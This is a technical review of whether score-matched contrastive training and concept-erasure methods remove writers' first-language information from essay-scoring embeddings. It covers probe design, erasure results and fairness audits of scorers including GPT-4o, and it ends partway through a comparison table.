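Exact alignment on the training essays would not guarantee alignment on new ones. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied linear encoders trained to bring together all examples of a class. In our case, the class is the score and a subclass is the writer's group within that score. At the lowest loss, all training examples of a class have the same embedding. Xue and colleagues proved that some encoders that reach this loss still let a linear classifier identify the subclass of new examples almost perfectly. When there are far more input features than training examples, an encoder can use accidental details of the training data to cancel the subclass difference there,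 and that cancellation fails on new data.

Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights does not separate the subclasses on new examples either. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent first separated the subclasses and later merged them, so stopping early would have left them distinguishable. Fan and Yun's contrastive training lasted two passes through the data, which is not comparable with the lengths of runs on simulated data, but a developer could check whether the group becomes harder to predict as training continues.

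### When useful content disappears as well

Two texts with equal scores can still differ in ways that matter for other tasks. A hiring panel might give a nurse and an electrician the same rating, but an encoder that maps both applications to the same point is useless for matching candidates to jobs. Similarly, a teacher can't get separate feedback on grammar and argument from an embedding that records only an overall score.

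In principle, the triplet margin loss can preserve differences within a class. In *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses*, Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed that with error-free labels, many different embeddings have zero loss without putting each class at a single point. They then proved that with random labelling errors, the expected loss is lowest only when each class collapses to a point. This happens because mislabelled examples keep the loss on some triplets above zero, so training continues to pull positives closer to their anchors.

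Essay scores are noisy labels too. Levi and colleagues' proof covers two classes and squared distances, so it does not carry over exactly, but it suggests that unlimited training on real scores would not end at the two-number construction. If the errors were unrelated to the group, such training would tend to remove the group coordinate, but it would also tend to remove the topic and other information.

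Levi and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how embeddings can lose content. They trained an encoder on the digits 0 to 5, labelled only as odd or even, and then checked whether each image's nearest neighbour showed the same digit. The digits matched 42.0 percent of the time when positives were chosen at random and 65.8 percent when the positive was the closest image with the same odd or even label. For digits left out of training, the figures were 35.2 and 42.3 percent.

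A developer could adapt this by choosing the closest essay from the other group with the same score as the positive. The two essays would then often have a similar topic and structure, so pulling their embeddings together would remove less of that information. But the groups are also likely to differ least in these pairs, and essays with stronger signs of the writer's first language might rarely serve as positives. Matching on both the essay question and the score would preserve the topic without favoring pairs with small group differences, though it would leave fewer possible pairs.

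Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed a different remedy, which adds a second loss that keeps each example apart from all the others. Each class collapses to a point if this loss has no weight, and every pair of examples is equally far apart, regardless of class, if it has all the weight. A suitable intermediate weight keeps examples of the same class close together but distinct. The proof requires almost as many dimensions as training examples, so it does not cover 768-dimensional embeddings of 17,000 essays. However, Lee and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments with fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

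An encoder can also keep the wrong shared feature. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, each pair was two small crops of the same picture. The embedding recorded the background colour almost perfectly, but predicting the object's class from it scored only 0.14, about chance for seven classes. When they also distorted the colours, the class score rose to 1.00. Similarly, if longer essays tend to score higher, essays with equal scores might have similar lengths, and an encoder could satisfy many triplets by recording length and ignoring the argument.

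### Comparing distances within and across groups

Pairs from different groups do not by themselves give a loss any reason to remove the group. A calculation by Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, makes this clear, although they drew the opposite conclusion. They used cross-group positives only for members of the privileged group with a favourable outcome, such as a man and a woman who both have high incomes. All other positives came from the anchor's own group. With Y for the outcome, h⁺ for the positive's embedding and π for the share of cross-group pairs, they derived

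$$I(h;h^+) = I(h;Y) + (1-\pi)\,I(h;G \mid Y)$$

I is mutual information, and training with their softmax loss raises the left-hand side. Because the last term has a plus sign, the loss rewards keeping group information at a given outcome when pairs come from the same group. Tayebi and colleagues concluded that the loss suppresses this information, but that would require a minus sign. If every pair crosses groups, as in Fan and Yun's triplets, the last term is zero and the loss neither rewards nor penalises keeping the information. Tayebi and colleagues' equation covers a softmax loss under simplifying assumptions, but its implication agrees with the two-number construction.

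Other methods add a term that depends directly on the group. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) combines an ordinary classification loss with two contrastive losses, one that pulls together texts with the same label and one that pushes apart texts from the same group. In the two-number construction, the second contrastive loss would act on the group coordinate, because all native writers' essays have the same value there. But it ignores the label, so it pushes apart two good essays by native writers while the first contrastive loss pulls them together. When quality and group are correlated, this push can also weaken the quality signal.

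Chi and colleagues limited the push to texts with the same label and the same group. Their reasoning starts from how well an embedding identifies the embedding of an altered copy of the same text. Under their assumptions, the group information left at a given label is approximately

$$I(h;G \mid Y) \approx I(h;h' \mid Y) - I(h;h' \mid G,Y)$$

where h′ is the copy's embedding. If the group is part of what links a text to its copy, the link is weaker among texts that all come from one group, and the difference is above zero. To reduce it, one loss pulls together all texts with the same label, and the other separates each text from others with the same label and group. Texts from different groups therefore mix, while individual texts stay distinct, which also protects some of the content that score matching can destroy.

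Barbano and colleagues' FairKL penalty addresses the missing comparison most directly. It compares an anchor's distances to positives that share its group with its distances to positives that don't, and penalises differences in their average and, in the fuller version, their spread. In the two-number construction, these distances are 0 and 1, so the penalty would be above zero even though the triplet loss is zero.

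Some algebra shows what equal averages would achieve. As before, a random pair from different groups with the same score has an average squared distance of Δ² + V(native) + V(ESL), where Δ is the distance between the groups' average embeddings and V is the spread within a group. For two random native writers' essays, the figure is 2V(native). If the averages are equal for native anchors and also for ESL anchors, then

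$$\Delta^2 = V_{\text{native}} - V_{\text{ESL}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta^2 = V_{\text{ESL}} - V_{\text{native}}$$

Both can be true only if Δ is zero and the two spreads are equal. The groups' average embeddings then coincide, but the essays can still differ from one another in topic and argument, and the groups' distributions could still differ in shape. With ordinary distances instead of squared ones, a standard statistical result shows that equal average distances in both directions make the two groups' distributions identical. If this held separately at each score, the embeddings would be fully independent of group among essays of equal quality, without collapsing to a point.

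Barbano and colleagues tested FairKL on images, so its effect on essay embeddings is still unmeasured. The distances would be hardest to estimate at the top of the scale, where ESL essays are scarce.

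## What do tests find when they look for the group afterwards?

No published test shows whether score-matched triplets remove first-language information from essay embeddings. Fan and Yun report no probe in either version of their study, nor do the papers on TriCon-Fair and FairFil. Researchers who probed embeddings after related kinds of training usually found less group information than before but rarely none, and linear probes sometimes missed most of what was left.

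### How to test an embedding for group information

The encoder has to stay fixed during the test, or training the probe could put group information into the embeddings. The probe also has to be new, because in adversarial training the encoder learns to defeat only the classifier it trained against. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which other classifiers of the same design could often still extract the group from embeddings that seemed protected.

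A sound test needs three separate sets of writers: one to train the encoder, one to train the probe and one to measure the probe's accuracy. If the same student's essays appear in both probe sets, the probe may recognise the student instead of the group. The encoder's training essays are unsuitable for either probe set, because Xue and colleagues proved that group differences can vanish on an encoder's training examples and reappear on new ones. If the differences have vanished, a probe trained on those essays would learn little, and its low accuracy would understate the leakage.

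Linear probes can miss information that nonlinear ones pick up. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a good essay and −1 for a weak one, and the second depends on both quality and group:

| | Good essay | Weak essay |
|---|---|---|
| Native writer | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| ESL writer | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

If all four kinds of essay are equally common, both numbers average zero in each group. A linear probe fitted by least squares therefore gives them no weight and performs at chance. A small neural network can learn to multiply the two numbers. The product is 1 for every native writer and −1 for every ESL writer, so the network classifies every writer correctly.

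Repeating the test within score bands would also expose the group here. Among good essays alone, the second number identifies the group, so even a linear probe will detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that gender in biographies may be unpredictable across all professions but predictable among nurses. Score bands also keep the probe's accuracy from being raised by what quality alone reveals about the group. Within each band, the researcher can sample equal numbers of native and ESL writers, so that guessing is right half the time.

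Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, reported description length as well as accuracy, because accuracy does not show how easily a probe can learn the group from the embeddings. Description length is the length of the message needed to tell someone who already has the embeddings which group each writer belongs to. The easier the group is to learn from the embeddings, the shorter the message. Compression is the message length without the embeddings divided by the length with them, so a value of 1 means that the embeddings do not help.

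Probe accuracy and compression can lead to very different conclusions. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested a linear erasure method called RLACE on BERT embeddings of biographies. The accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe hardly changed, from 99.3 to 98.6 percent, but compression fell from 30.8 to 13.3. The drop in compression means gender had become harder to learn, although a probe with enough training data could still predict it almost perfectly.

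### What association tests, stereotype scores and plots miss

The history of nullspace projection shows why a probe is necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method for editing finished embeddings without retraining the encoder. It first trains a linear classifier to predict the group, then removes the part of each embedding h that the classifier used:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

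Here w is the classifier's weight vector. Afterwards w·h′ is zero for every text, so the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Another linear classifier may still predict the group from a different direction, so the method repeats the two steps until new linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried it on GloVe, an older kind of embedding with one fixed vector per word. Before the edit, a linear probe perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of editing, the probe's accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than guessing, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent.

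The same edited vectors appeared free of gender information on two other checks. Three association tests, which compared men's and women's names with words about careers, family, art and science, no longer gave a significant result. Before the edit, a two-dimensional plot showed male and female words as separate clusters, with an overlap of 84 percent between cluster and gender. After the edit, the overlap was below 1 percent.

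Association tests compare only averages, but a classifier can still tell members of two groups apart when the groups' averages are identical, as they are for native and ESL writers in the four-essay example above. A plot discards nearly all of the embedding's dimensions, and the group may be visible only in the discarded ones. Stereotype scores such as StereoSet's do not measure whether someone could predict a writer's group from an embedding.

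Iskander and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiment with several erasure methods and trained new probes after each:

| Method | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Nullspace projection | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Kernelized erasure was designed to remove some nonlinear information, but it did not protect against a different kind of nonlinear probe. After both RLACE and kernelized erasure, none of the three association tests found a significant association at the usual 5 percent level, even though a nonlinear probe still predicted the group correctly more than 92 percent of the time. Iskander and colleagues' own method, gradient-based projection, works like nullspace projection but uses a neural network as the classifier in each round.

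One failed nonlinear probe is not enough to show that the group is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues report in a footnote that a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a common nonlinear classifier, did no better than chance on their edited word vectors. Iskander and colleagues used the same kind of classifier after the same erasure method, with training and test words from the same source, and got 94.4 percent. They do not explain the difference. The classifier's settings may be responsible, so a careful test should try several probes and tune each one.

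### The missing test for the essay scorer

A probe trained on all of Fan and Yun's data could easily give a misleading result. All 6,500 or so essays in ELLIPSE are by English learners, so a probe can label them correctly by recognising the collection from its topics or essay lengths. In the November version, Fan and Yun count about 21,010 native and 3,276 ESL essays in ASAP 2.0. A probe that labelled every essay in the merged data native would be right 68 percent of the time. If it labelled the ELLIPSE essays ESL and all the others native, it would be right 89 percent of the time but miss every ESL writer in ASAP 2.0.

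The test should therefore use only ASAP 2.0 and pair each ESL essay with a native writer's essay that has the same score and answers the same question. Guessing would then be right half the time, and neither quality nor topic would help the probe tell the two groups apart.

Sample size is the main difficulty. Fan and Yun hold out a fifth of the essays, which leaves about 655 ESL essays from ASAP 2.0. The roughly 17,000 native and 2,600 ESL essays used so far match the other four-fifths. Training the probe on half of the held-out pairs would leave about 330 pairs, or 660 essays, for testing. With a test set that small, any accuracy below about 54 percent would be hard to distinguish from guessing. A researcher could get more precision by retraining the encoder five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and rotating the probe's training and test sets so that all 3,276 ESL essays are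 tested once.

Even then, the result for top-scoring essays would be uncertain because so few of them are by ESL writers. If ESL writers earned top scores as often as everyone else, the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points for essays scored 5 or 6, and 13 points for those scored 6 alone. Fan and Yun list 731 essays above 0.80 in their analysis of cut-offs, but do not say how many are ESL essays from ASAP 2.0.

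The researcher should run the same probes on four versions of the encoder:

1. DeBERTa before any training on essays.
2. The ordinary scorer, trained only on human scores.
3. The encoder immediately after triplet training.
4. The finished scorer, after training with the new scoring head.

The ordinary scorer is the right comparison because training on scores may itself remove some group information. The last version matters because, in the November procedure, the encoder's top two layers and the low-rank matrices keep changing along with the new head, which could bring group information back. The high-score gap, which was 0.062 with these changes and 0.063 without them, does not show whether this happens.

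If linear and nonlinear probes were both well above 50 percent on the ordinary scorer and close to 50 percent on the finished one in every score band, that would be good evidence of conditional removal. If only the linear probe fell, triplet training would have hidden the group from a linear scoring head but not from a more complex model later trained on the same embeddings. If neither fell, the smaller gap must have some other cause, such as the compression of high scores.

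Fan and Yun's adversarial baseline should also be probed. It narrowed the high-score gap by 31.1 percent but lowered QWK from 0.728 to 0.701. Only a probe could show whether it removed more first-language information than triplet training did.

The method may have worked even if accuracy is somewhat above 50 percent. Two essays can have the same overall score because one has better grammar and the other a better argument. If ESL essays tend to have weaker grammar but better arguments than other essays with the same score, an embedding that accurately records both qualities will still reveal something about the group.

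### Contrastive losses that penalise group clusters

Shen and colleagues did probe their embeddings, and their method acts on the group more directly than triplets do, because one of its two contrastive losses pushes apart texts from the same group. They kept a pretrained encoder fixed, trained a two-layer network on top of it, and then trained a linear probe on that network's output. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent:

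| Data | Group | Ordinary training | Nullspace projection | Adversarial training | Contrastive losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (sentiment) | Dialect | 85.75 | 68.15 | 81.98 | 55.75 |
| Tweets (hate speech) | Age | 62.70 | 56.81 | 58.44 | 52.84 |
| Biographies (profession) | Gender | 99.24 | 92.77 | 71.41 | 75.20 |
| Photographs (activity) | Gender | 72.78 | 60.10 | 67.31 | 64.44 |

The contrastive losses worked best on both sets of tweets, but adversarial training left the least gender information in the biographies, and nullspace projection left the least in the photographs. Sentiment accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.8 percent, and accuracy on the other three tasks fell by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Shen and colleagues state the guessing rate only for the sentiment tweets, where it is 50 percent, so the results for the other datasets show how much leakage fell but not how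 much was left.

The result for the sentiment tweets may overstate how much dialect information was removed. Shen and colleagues trained the probe on the training set, in which 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 percent of the sad ones in Standard American English. The probe could therefore predict dialect with 80 percent accuracy from sentiment alone, but sentiment was no help on the test set, which was balanced. If an encoder separates happy and sad tweets more cleanly, the probe may rely on sentiment, and its test accuracy will then understate how much dialect information is available. Training the probe on balanced tweets would avoid this problem.

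Shen and colleagues also tested a two-stage version, closer to Fan and Yun's procedure, which used contrastive training first and then trained a separate classifier. On the sentiment tweets it did about as well as joint training, with a probe accuracy of 57.0 percent. On the biographies it reduced probe accuracy to 66.7 percent, but accuracy in predicting the profession dropped from 82.2 to 56.6 percent. Contrastive training alone had removed much of the information the classifier needed to distinguish 28 professions.

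A smaller experiment used only the biographies of nurses and surgeons. The contrastive losses lowered a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.1 to 85.6 percent. A probe that received only the model's output for the profession was also 85.6 percent accurate, since most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men. The embedding apparently gave a linear probe little information about gender beyond what the profession reveals. Training separate probes on nurses and on surgeons would have shown whether this is true, as training a separate probe for each score band would for essays.

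None of these experiments used a nonlinear probe. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a linear attacker and leave nonlinear ones to future work. Given the results with nullspace projection, their figures are best treated as a lower limit on the leakage.

### Nonlinear probes after training on word pairs

Kenneweg and colleagues, who trained BERT to bring together sentences that differ only in a gendered word, used both kinds of probe. They put the name of an occupation into a neutral sentence and trained a probe to predict, from the sentence's embedding, how stereotypically male or female people consider that occupation. They reported the probe's squared error, which was 0.0197 for a model that always predicted the average. Dividing each error by 0.0197 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the variation in stereotype ratings that the probe could explain:

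| Embeddings | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 76% | 91% |
| Nullspace projection | 20% | 89% |
| Word-pair training | 19% | 19% |

Nullspace projection and word-pair training do equally well when tested with a linear probe, but a nonlinear probe shows that nullspace projection left almost all the group information in the embeddings. Word-pair training may have done much better on this test because it changes the whole encoder and doesn't specifically target linear information.

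The benefit was less reliable once the encoder had learned a task. Kenneweg and colleagues fine-tuned it on three tasks, applying the word-pair loss during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The nonlinear probe explained 3 percent of the variation when the encoder had been fine-tuned on question answering, 34 percent for grammatical acceptability and 57 percent for sentiment analysis. For ordinary BERT, the figures were 64, 84 and 87 percent. When they applied the loss only during fine-tuning, the probe still explained 73 to 85 percent. This last setup is roughly that of an essay-scoring developer who starts from a standard encoder and adds a debiasing loss for a few passes through the data.

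In a further test, the nonlinear probe only had to predict whether an occupation was stereotypically male or female. Its accuracy fell from 99.84 to 83.75 percent after word-pair training, close to the 83.33 percent it would have scored by always answering "male". However, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings barely changed, so a developer relying on the plot would have concluded that the training had failed.

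But 83.75 percent does not prove that the information was gone either. With five male occupations for every female one, a probe can score close to the guessing rate by labeling almost every occupation male, even if it detects some signal of which ones lean female. The 19 percent in the table comes from the same encoder.

The probes also measured only what the embedding reveals about occupations mentioned in a sentence, so they do not show whether style or topic still reveals the writer's gender.

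### What newer erasure methods can guarantee

A developer who finds group information after triplet training could try to erase it from the finished embeddings. Nullspace projection can do this within score bands by training each new group classifier on essays from one randomly chosen band. Ravfogel and colleagues did the same with professions in place of score bands. This comes closer to removing group information conditional on score, but it still protects only against linear probes.

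Removing nonlinear information is much harder, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes it as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that existing methods remained vulnerable to nonlinear probes. The paper's method removes the group gradually, so a developer can see how much useful information they lose with each further reduction in leakage. Less useful information was lost from the embeddings of more capable models, in which the group was easier to separate from other content.

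Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee against all probes, under strict conditions. They train one network to turn an embedding h into an erased version z, and a second network to rebuild h from z and the group label G. The loss has two parts:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}(z, G)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z, G)$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the original. If it is zero, z has lost only group information, since the second network can rebuild the original from z and the group label. HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only if z and G are independent. If the erased embedding meets both conditions exactly, no probe of any kind can predict the group from it.

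Real training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which is false for essays whenever native and ESL writers have different average scores. In Simai and colleagues' simulations, a small dependence did little harm, so their method may still be useful where the groups' scores are similar. A version that required independence only among essays with the same score would suit essay grading better, but they did not analyse that condition.

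### Evidence from speech, images and CVs

Contrastive training does not remove group information unless something in the pairs or the loss discourages the encoder from keeping it. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained an encoder to match two altered copies of the same voice recording. On speakers the encoder had not been trained on, a linear probe identified gender with 89.7 percent accuracy and a nonlinear probe with 91.0 percent. About 80 percent of the speakers were men, so the probes were ten or eleven points more accurate than always answering "male".

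Adding adversarial training reduced these figures to 67.5 and 70.0 percent at the strongest setting. Both are below the 80 percent from guessing, but the embeddings could still contain gender information. A probe that correctly classifies 70 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women detects gender, even though its overall accuracy is only 70 percent. Olijslager and colleagues adjusted their training for the unequal group sizes, which can produce this pattern. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would have shown how much gender information remained.

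Reducing the leakage also made the embeddings worse at the encoder's task, telling whether two recordings came from the same speaker. AUC fell from 0.83 at the weakest adversarial setting to 0.62 at the strongest. A second design, which sent demographic information into a separate part of the embedding, left speaker recognition close to chance.

In image embeddings, group information can be spread across many numbers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, studied face photographs encoded by CLIP, a model trained contrastively to match images with captions. Replacing the 100 of CLIP's 512 embedding numbers that best predicted gender with neutral values lowered a linear probe's accuracy only from 94.7 to 94.0 percent. Removing directions, which can combine all 512 numbers, lowered it further, to 92.9 percent with one direction removed, 67.7 percent with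 five and 59.3 percent with ten.

Removing directions that predict one attribute can also remove information about another. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions that predicted age, the gender probe's accuracy fell to 55.5 percent, lower than when they removed ten directions that predicted gender. In an essay embedding, directions that predict first language might also contain information about grammar that the scoring head uses. Zhao and colleagues used only linear probes, so their embeddings may contain gender information that the probes missed.

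The exact amounts measured in speech and images are a poor guide to essays, because a voice reveals gender through pitch, and a face through its appearance, much more directly than an essay reveals its writer's first language. Neither study used positives from different groups. Two copies of a recording always have the same speaker, so the training did not push the model to discard gender, and the fact that gender remained is weak evidence about score-matched triplets. The finding that group information is spread over many directions applies better to essays, because Ravfogel and colleagues found the same in text when they used 300 linear classifiers in succession to remove gender from BERT embeddings of biographies.

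*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) provides more direct evidence about text. It tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs, split evenly between men and women. A nonlinear probe received each CV's structured data, such as education and experience, along with an embedding of a short biography. It predicted gender with 97 to 99.5 percent accuracy from the original biographies. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, its accuracy was still 74.5 to 80.2 percent. The highest figure came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which is more capable than most of the other models.

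Comparing two of the nine models gives a rough check on whether general-purpose contrastive training removes gender information. A probe predicted gender from MPNet's embeddings of the scrubbed biographies with 77.0 percent accuracy, and with 75.4 percent accuracy when MPNet had been fine-tuned contrastively on pairs of sentences. Training that only pulls related sentences together seems to leave most of the gender information in place.

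Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then trained a scoring model against an adversary that tried to predict gender. With the original biographies, the model's scores for men and women became more alike for all nine embeddings. With the scrubbed biographies, the effect on fairness was inconsistent. They did not train a new gender probe after the adversarial training, so their results don't show how much gender information was left.

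## Does less group information mean fairer scores?

A probe can find the writer's group in an embedding even if the scoring head gives that information no weight. Leftover group information is therefore not proof of unfair scores, and removing it may not make scores fairer. But Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of a link in essay scoring. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, the 2024 large language model GPT-4o made bigger scoring errors on ESL essays when it could tell that the writer was not a native speaker.

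### GPT-4o's guesses and its scoring errors

Yang and colleagues used 5,592 essays by US school students, 561 of them ESL writers. In one session, GPT-4o guessed from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker. In a separate session, it scored the essay from 1 to 6, using the rubric and three scored examples. Yang and colleagues then fitted a regression to the scoring errors:

$$\text{error} = 0.457 - 0.084\,E - 0.163\,C + 0.502\,EC$$

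E is 1 for an ESL writer, and C is 1 if GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly. The last coefficient has a standard error of 0.074, so it is well clear of zero. The equation gives these average errors:

| | Guess wrong or uncertain | Guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| ESL writers | 0.37 | 0.71 |

It is unclear whether the ESL writers lost or gained marks. The errors must be signed, because some of the averages for single topics are negative, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low.

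The result is also only a correlation. GPT-4o did not have its guess when it scored the essay, and nobody tested whether changing what it could detect would change the score. The same features of the writing could explain both the correct guess and the scoring error. GPT-4o is most likely to recognise ESL writers who leave out many articles. If it penalises missing articles more or less than human raters do, its errors will be largest for those writers, even if the group plays no part in the score. The native writers it mistook for ESL writers probably made similar slips. The right-hand column may therefore compare the ESL essays with the most slips to the native essays with the fewest.

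The regression does not adjust for the human score. A separate measure that does also showed a significant group difference only among correctly identified writers. But the pattern varied by topic. The last coefficient was 0.72 for essays on distance learning, the topic of two-thirds of the ESL essays, and −0.49 for essays on mandatory extracurricular activities.

### What a scorer's hidden state reveals

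Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained XLNet to score essays from the same collection, then froze it and trained linear probes on its hidden state, the embedding that feeds the scoring head. They measured the probes' success with kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On the distance-learning question, the probe identified English learners with a kappa of 0.75. A separate XLNet model trained only to identify them reached 0.77, so the scorer's embedding contained nearly as much of this information as that model could extract. On the ten other questions with results for English learners, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.33.

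When human scores were equal, XLNet scored English learners 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students, but this difference was not statistically significant. It scored Black students 0.07 lower than White students and girls 0.06 higher than boys, and both differences were significant.

If group information caused the unfairness, the gap should be largest on the questions where the probe does best. The two largest gaps, 0.37 and 0.33, are on questions where the probe did no better than guessing, though the distance-learning question also has a fairly large gap, 0.28. Across all eleven questions, the correlation between kappa and gap size is −0.23. This is weak evidence against a link, because questions with few English learners give unreliable gaps and provide little data for training a probe.

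Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that they could not tell whether XLNet used the group information when scoring. As a possible remedy, they suggest restricting the scoring head to directions that the group probe does not use. This would also serve as a test, because if the gap narrowed while accuracy held up, the head had probably been using group information.

### Differences among first languages

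Both studies treated English learners as a single group, but *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compared writers with different first languages. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 scored essays, then tested it on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The test set had 1,100 essays by native speakers of each of 11 languages.

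The public data give each essay's band (low, medium or high) but not its exact human score, so Gayed compared the model's scores among essays in the same band. The middle column below shows how far each group's scores were from the band average, in standard deviations. The last column shows how often the model also placed high-band essays in the high band.

| First language | Offset | High-band essays rated high |
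|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 85.6% |
| French | +0.32 | 79.3% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 79.8% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 75.1% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 74.4% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 70.6% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 68.6% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 57.5% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 59.3% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 51.6% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 57.7% |

The model scored writers from the four European-language groups higher than Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers in every band. On its scale, which runs to 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The model placed almost half of the high-band Japanese essays in the medium band. A shortage of training examples does not explain the gap, since Chinese writers supplied more of the 480 training essays than any other group.

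Gayed could not rule out that the European writers' essays were better within each band. By a rough calculation, this would explain only part of the gap. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches the published share of essays in each band, quality differences within bands would produce gaps of about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13 points. Random errors by the human raters could widen these gaps, because raters are more likely to have underrated an essay in a given band if it comes from a stronger group.

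Gayed did not probe the model's embeddings, so the audit shows how large a first-language gap can be but not what caused it. It also shows a limit of triplets that distinguish only between native and ESL writers. These triplets never require a German writer's essay to be close to an equally good Korean writer's essay, so the average gap between native and ESL writers could disappear while Korean writers still lost marks and German writers gained them.

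### Changing the information and watching the decisions

Experiments that alter the group information give stronger evidence about causation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. When the prompt included realistic details about the company or limited selection to the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

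In the open-weight models, they then found the direction along which the average activations for two groups differed, and moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint along that direction. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models had evidently been using group information, so neutralising it made their decisions more equal.

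Removing only part of the group information can make scores less fair. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) used GloVe word vectors to train a network that predicted occupations from biographies, and tested three ways of removing gender. Standard debiasing removed the gender direction from neutral words but kept it in words such as "he" and "she". Strong debiasing removed it from every word and also gave paired words such as "he" and "she" the same vector. Scrubbing deleted the gendered words from the text.

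The gap in the table is the average difference between men and women in how often the network correctly predicted their occupation. The gender probe used the network's final representation of the whole biography.

| Input | Gender probe | Gap, in points | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 86% | 9.1 | 81.8% |
| Standard debiasing | 88% | 11.9 | 80.7% |
| Scrubbing | 68% | 7.0 | 80.4% |
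| Strong debiasing | 66% | 6.9 | 81.7% |

Standard debiasing made the network less fair because it removed noise that had partly hidden the signal from the gendered words. About 95 percent of the words in a biography are neutral, but their vectors have small gender components that vary from word to word. Suppose a biography has five gendered words that each contribute 1 unit towards the correct gender, and 95 neutral words that each contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The signal is 5 units and the noise about 4.9, so the total points to the correct gender about 85 percent of the time. If debiasing sets the neutral words' contributions to zero, only the signal remains and the total always points to the correct gender.

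After standard debiasing, the word vectors contained less gender information, but the representation of the whole biography contained slightly more. Across all four versions, the gap was larger when that representation contained more gender information. Triplet training could have the same side effect if it removed differences in topic and style faster than the difference between groups. A developer should therefore probe the embedding that the scoring head receives.

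Group information can also reach a model through inputs that have not been edited. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Nullspace projection on its word vectors widened the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 17.4 to 22.4 points. The system also used a second set of embeddings, which Dawkins left unedited. An essay scorer that combines an embedding with counts of grammatical errors would likewise have a second source of information about the writer's first language.

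### Why leakage is a poor predictor of fairness

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage and fairness across many methods. They returned to the sentiment tweets and biographies from their 2021 work on contrastive losses, this time with nonlinear probes. For each label, they measured the difference between groups in how often the classifier was right, then combined these differences into one gap. The table shows six of the eight methods:

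| Method | Tweets: probe | Tweets: gap | Biographies: probe | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| Nullspace projection | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive losses | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

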